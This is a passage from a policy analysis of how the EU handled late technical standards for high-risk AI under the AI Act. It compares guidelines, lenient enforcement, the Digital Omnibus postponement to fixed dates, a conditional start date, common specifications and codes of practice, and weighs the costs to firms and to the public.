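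In April 2025 the Commission still intended to keep the original date of August 2026, even though CEN and CENELEC had just announced that the AI standards would be delayed into 2026. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that providers could develop high-risk systems without the standards, and that the Commission might offer "temporary alternative solutions" if necessary (Kroet, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*).

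Guidelines are attractive because the Commission can publish them without a ballot of national standards bodies or a vote in Parliament, and the public gets the law's protection on the promised day. But the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were late too. The Act required the Commission to explain by 2 February 2026 which systems count as high-risk, which a firm has to know before it can plan anything else. According to Andrews's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*, the Commission missed that date because it was still working through months of feedback. It planned to publish a draft by the end of February, then postponed that too, according to CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance*.

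The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, 75 days before the high-risk duties were then due to begin. It extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. If it does so on 31 December, the guidelines will be 332 days late. If the EU had kept the original start date for the duties, firms would have had only a draft to work from when the duties began.

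Guidelines also give firms less protection than a cited standard, because following them does not shift the burden of proof to the authority. Even so, Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expects authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation, so a firm that classifies its product differently should keep a written record of its reasons.

These guidelines also cover only classification. They can help the recruitment software firm decide whether its product is high-risk, but they do not explain how to measure bias. The amended Act provides for guidelines on the requirements themselves, but the amending regulation sets no date for them. It does set a date, 1 August 2027, for guidelines on combining the AI requirements with existing product rules.

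Lenient enforcement means the duties apply but authorities refrain from imposing penalties for a time. The EU wrote a version of this into the Act for general-purpose AI models. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the rules became enforceable only a year later, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

Informal leniency would be harder to arrange for high-risk systems, because national authorities enforce most of those rules and a promise from the Commission would not bind them. Writing an enforcement delay into the law would require an amendment, just as setting a new date would. Leniency also does not make a product lawful. A biometric provider that needs a certificate from a notified body still cannot legally sell without one, and a cautious customer may refuse to buy a noncompliant product even if nobody will fine the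 seller.

### Set a later fixed date

The EU chose this option in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission proposes the amendment | 19 November 2025 |
| Council agrees its negotiating position | 13 March 2026 |
| Parliament approves the final text | 16 June 2026 |
| Council approves it | 29 June 2026 |
| Parliament and Council sign it | 8 July 2026 |
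| Official Journal publishes it | 24 July 2026 |
| Amendment enters into force | 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk duties would have begun | 2 August 2026 |

The dates from June onwards come from the Official Journal. Other accounts differ. The European Parliament's research note, for example, dates the adoption to 29 May.

The amendment took 250 days and entered into force six days before the original deadline. The institutions had expected to agree in late April, but a dispute over AI in regulated products delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A disagreement about another part of the bill therefore put the postponement at risk. Until late July, a firm that stopped preparing risked being unready if the bill did not pass in time.

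A bill that changes only dates can become law much faster. In 2025 the EU used a short directive to postpone some of its sustainability reporting duties. The Commission proposed it on 26 February, and it entered into force 50 days later, on 17 April. The EU dealt with the more disputed changes to those duties separately. For radio equipment, the Commission could change the date itself because it had set the date in its own delegated regulation.

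If lawmakers again needed 250 days to move the December 2027 date, the Commission would have to propose the change by 27 March 2027. At the pace of EN 18286, it would not cite the risk management standard until 21 April, so it would have to decide whether to ask for more time before knowing whether that standard had succeeded. If the procedure took 50 days, the Commission could wait until 13 October.

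A fixed date is easy to plan around, but lawmakers have to guess when the standards will be ready. The standards may not be ready by that date either, or they may be ready earlier, in which case the public waits longer than necessary for the law's protections.

### Tie the date to the standards

The Commission had first proposed a way to avoid that guess. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it would have adopted a decision confirming that enough support for compliance was available. The duties would have begun six months later for the sensitive uses in Annex III and 12 months later for AI in regulated products, with final cut-off dates in case the decision came late or never. For the Annex III uses, the rule was:

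date of application = the earlier of (decision + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that support was available, the duties would have begun on 1 September. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference, because the cut-off would have come first. For regulated products, the cut-off was 2 August 2028, so the last useful decision date was 2 August 2027.

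In theory, this rule protects firms from duties that begin before the standards are ready, and the public from an unnecessarily long wait. The cut-offs limited the protection for firms, since the duties would have started in December 2027 even without standards. The protection for the public depended on what the Commission accepted as enough support. The proposal mentioned harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines but did not require all three, so the Commission could have started the six-month period based on guidelines alone.

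Six months is also half the time that firms interviewed by Kilian and colleagues said they needed for one standard. A firm that waited for the decision before starting work would have been six months short. The rule would have suited the firms that needed it least, those that were already well prepared.

EU law on construction products has long tied duties to standards more strictly. A manufacturer's duty to declare a product's performance generally begins only when a harmonised standard covers the product and a transition period has ended. This guarantees that the manufacturer has a method to follow, but the duty never begins if the standard is never finished. The model would be risky for AI, where businesses help to write the standards and could postpone their own duties by working slowly.

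### Why the EU chose fixed dates

Parliament and the Council rejected the conditional start. The Council had favoured fixed deadlines in its position of 13 March, according to a European Parliament briefing (2026). VinciWorks' *The Digital Omnibus isn’t a way to just buy time* reported that Parliament's legal affairs committee objected in a draft opinion to "floating" dates.

The two committees in charge of the bill then voted 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, for fixed dates. They wanted "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament took the same position by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

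A conditional date would have forced firms to plan for any start date between early 2027 and December of that year. It would also have made the Commission judge its own work, since it writes the guidelines and decides when to cite standards. The Commission might have waited for the cut-off under pressure from industry, or declared limited guidance sufficient under pressure from civil society.

The legislature adopted the proposed cut-offs as the new fixed dates, which ruled out an earlier start. The public probably lost little, because if the Commission had waited for the full set of standards, the rules would almost certainly have started at the cut-offs anyway.

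The preamble to the final regulation still says the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time". But a preamble does not create a binding duty, and the regulation provides no automatic extension if the Commission fails to do so.

### Adopt common specifications

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write the missing technical rules itself if it meets two conditions:

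- It has requested a standard, and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed its deadline, or produced a standard that does not comply with the request or does not sufficiently address fundamental rights.
- No cited standard covers the requirements, and the Commission does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 31 August 2025, so the first condition is met. The second is debatable because the Act does not define a reasonable period. The Commission would have a weak case for writing its own rules on risk management if it expects to cite the risk management standard in the spring. Its case is stronger for data quality, accuracy and robustness, for which it may not cite standards until 2028. EN 18286 should not prevent the Commission from writing these rules, because it covers quality management, while Article 41 concerns the requirements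 for the AI systems themselves.

The Commission must first inform the committee of national officials that deals with standardisation. It then drafts the text, consults the Act's advisory forum of businesses, civil society and researchers, and puts the draft to a vote of member states' representatives. No rule limits how long the drafting takes.

The record for medical devices is not encouraging. The Medical Device Regulation required common specifications for products such as coloured contact lenses, which have no medical purpose but carry similar risks to medical devices. The original deadline was 26 May 2020, but the Commission did not adopt them until 1 December 2022, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346. That was 30 months late and more than five and a half years after the EU adopted the law. The pandemic fell within that period, so AI specifications might well be faster.

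The code of practice for general-purpose AI took 283 days, which is a more hopeful comparison. If the Commission started on 1 January 2027 and matched that pace, it would have a text on 11 October, 52 days before the high-risk duties begin. Member states would still have to vote on it. To give firms six months with a finished text, the Commission would have had to start by 23 August 2026.

The European Commission could write common specifications faster by starting from JTC 21's drafts, though it would probably need permission from CEN and CENELEC, which hold the copyright. It would also inherit the disagreements that have delayed those drafts. Choosing a bias metric is as hard for an official as for a committee, but a vote of member states can settle the choice without consensus among the experts.

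Common specifications are the only substitute that carries the presumption of conformity, and the only one that can let biometric providers assess themselves. Public authorities would also make the decision, which would answer some objections to private standard-setting. But the Commission has few technical staff for the work, and firms might have to adapt twice, because when the Commission cites a standard on the same requirement, it must repeal the overlapping part of its specifications.

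Common specifications therefore seem most useful for a narrow gap, such as a missing robustness standard that prevents biometric providers from assessing themselves. The Commission would have to prepare them while the committee is still working and accept that it may never need them.

### Use a code of practice

For general-purpose AI models, the Act relied on a code of practice from the beginning. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting under the Commission's AI Office, and about 1,000 participants could comment.

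| Event | Date | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Opening meeting | 30 September 2024 | |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 45 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 35 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 82 |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | 121 |
| **Total** | | **283** |

The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but it was 69 days late. The duties began on 2 August, which left firms 23 days with the final text. The Commission confirmed that the code was adequate only on 1 August. Firms had already seen three drafts, but nearly half the total time went into the last revision, when providers could not be sure which parts would be kept.

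Even so, the code took about a quarter of the 1,158 days that EN 18286 took from request to publication. It was faster partly because the experts who led the drafting could settle disputes without consensus among the participants, and because the text did not have to go to national ballots.

Following the code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, because the Act reserves that presumption for cited standards and common specifications. A standard goes through national votes and a Commission check before it is cited, and member states vote on common specifications. The code went through neither procedure. A provider can use the code to show how it complies, but a regulator that doubts the provider does not have to disprove conformity.

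The original Act let the Commission give a code general validity in the EU through an implementing act. The EU removed this power in 2026, reasoning that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need that form of approval.

A code is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign the one for general-purpose AI, so it has to show compliance in other ways. Such refusals are less of a problem for general-purpose AI because a few large companies provide most of the important models and one regulator, the AI Office, can deal with each directly. They would be a bigger problem for high-risk AI, which has many more providers and 27 sets of national authorities.

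A code on bias testing could still help the recruitment software firm, which assesses its own product in any case. But the call-centre firm whose software infers emotions would still need a notified body to assess its product.

### Whether postponement gives firms certainty and saves them money

Industry mainly argued that firms could not prepare properly for rules whose technical content was missing. More than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, largely on these grounds, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Chamber of Progress, a US technology industry group, pointed out that the Commission had missed its own deadline and asked that companies get "the same breathing room". Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, similarly told Parliament in January 2026 that the extra time would provide legal certainty for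 innovators.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act as an adviser in Parliament, replied that the proposal itself created uncertainty. Nobody knew whether it would pass, or in what form, while the August deadline remained the law. She told Andrews that the Commission also seemed to have worked on the amendment instead of the guidance it owed.

Caroli was right about the months of negotiation, since the amendment arrived with only six days to spare. Once in force, it gave firms a clear date. But in the summer of 2025 Commission representatives had promised to keep to the original timeline. Firms that remember this may doubt the new date too, delay their preparations, and then ask for more time because they are not ready.

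A later date also leaves the recruitment firm unsure which measure of bias an authority will accept, even though it now knows when its duties begin. The firm will find out only if the standards are ready by then and settle the question.

Postponement plausibly saves money, but the amount is hard to measure. The European Commission estimated that its whole proposal could save €297.2 million to €433.2 million, but that total also covers simpler paperwork and other changes. The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, on the grounds that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested". That is hard to accept, since Parliament and the Council later chose fixed dates over conditional ones.

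Much of the work is only postponed, because the recruitment firm must still collect test data and write its procedures. But it can avoid doing the work with its own metric and then repeating it with the standard's, which in the earlier example would take at least another six months. Biometric providers could save more if the standards arrive in time to let them do without a notified body.

### What the public and prepared firms lose

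Civil society groups objected that people would go without the Act's protection for longer. A coalition of 127 civil society organisations, trade unions and public interest groups urged the Commission to drop its plans, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. Finance Watch, an NGO that works on financial regulation, gave the example of a person refused a loan because of a biased model, who might have no recourse and might not even know about the decision.

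People assessed by a lender's AI model already have some legal recourse. EU data protection law gives them some rights over fully automated decisions, including the right to ask for human review, and discrimination law also applies. But these rights mainly help people who suspect that something went wrong. The AI Act's testing duties are meant to find bias before the lender uses the model, which protects people who would never have complained.

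Suppose a lender's biased model wrongly refuses 50 applicants a month. Over the 16-month postponement, it would wrongly refuse 800 people. The postponement would have caused only the refusals that the Act would have prevented. That number could be well below 800 if firms without a standard had chosen poor tests, but it would not be zero.

The harm can also last longer than 16 months, because every model launched between August 2026 and December 2027 can now benefit from the exemption for systems already on the market. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems intended for private users, such as banks, have no end date. A provider with a nearly finished product has a reason to launch it in November 2027 and then change it as little as possible to keep the exemption. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties without this effect by keeping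 the original cut-off for the exemption or by setting an end date for private systems as well.

Some members of Parliament also questioned how much large technology companies had influenced the proposal. It followed months of pressure from the US government, but that does not prove the pressure caused it, and European firms wanted a delay too.

Postponement is also unfair to firms that prepared on time. Companies told Kilian and colleagues they expected to spend €100,000 a year on compliance staff. At that rate, a competitor that waited could avoid about €133,000 over 16 months (100,000 × 16 ÷ 12) and spend it on its product.

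Defenders of postponement can reply that a firm that prepared early keeps much of the value of its test data and design changes. It can also advertise its testing to customers and will have less to do in 2027. It keeps less of the value of money spent on lawyers or on a certificate it may no longer need. Postponement is more unfair to prepared firms the later it is decided. By 27 July 2026, a firm aiming to comply on 2 August had already spent almost everything it would spend on preparing. Postponing a year earlier, after CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays", would have spared such firms much of this disadvantage.

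### Whether a later date weakens pressure on the standards writers

A postponement might slow a committee down, because a deadline can push it to compromise, but events before the Omnibus give this argument limited support. CEN and CENELEC missed both their 2025 deadlines while the law was still due to apply in August 2026. The pressure did lead them to adopt faster procedures a month before the Commission proposed the postponement, but even then they aimed to deliver the standards only after the duties were supposed to begin.

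Deadline pressure therefore seems to have changed how the committee worked without making the original date achievable. The new fixed dates keep some of that pressure, which a purely conditional date would have weakened.

More pressure also cannot settle questions that the legislature left open. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus from the opposite side to the civil society groups. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, the changes "more cosmetic than real", and the postponement merely a way for Brussels to gain time.

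Her criticism is too broad in one respect, because the amendment did simplify quality management and documentation for small firms. But it left the main requirements unchanged, including the rule that remaining risks must be "acceptable". If disagreement over what "acceptable" means is partly causing the delay, another 16 months may not resolve it.

Lowering the requirements, as Raposo's argument suggests, would make the standards easier to write but would protect the public less. Lawmakers could also make the requirements more precise without lowering them, for example by specifying who decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable and what evidence that person must consider. JTC 21 would then have fewer political choices to make, and firms would have more guidance even before the standards arrive.
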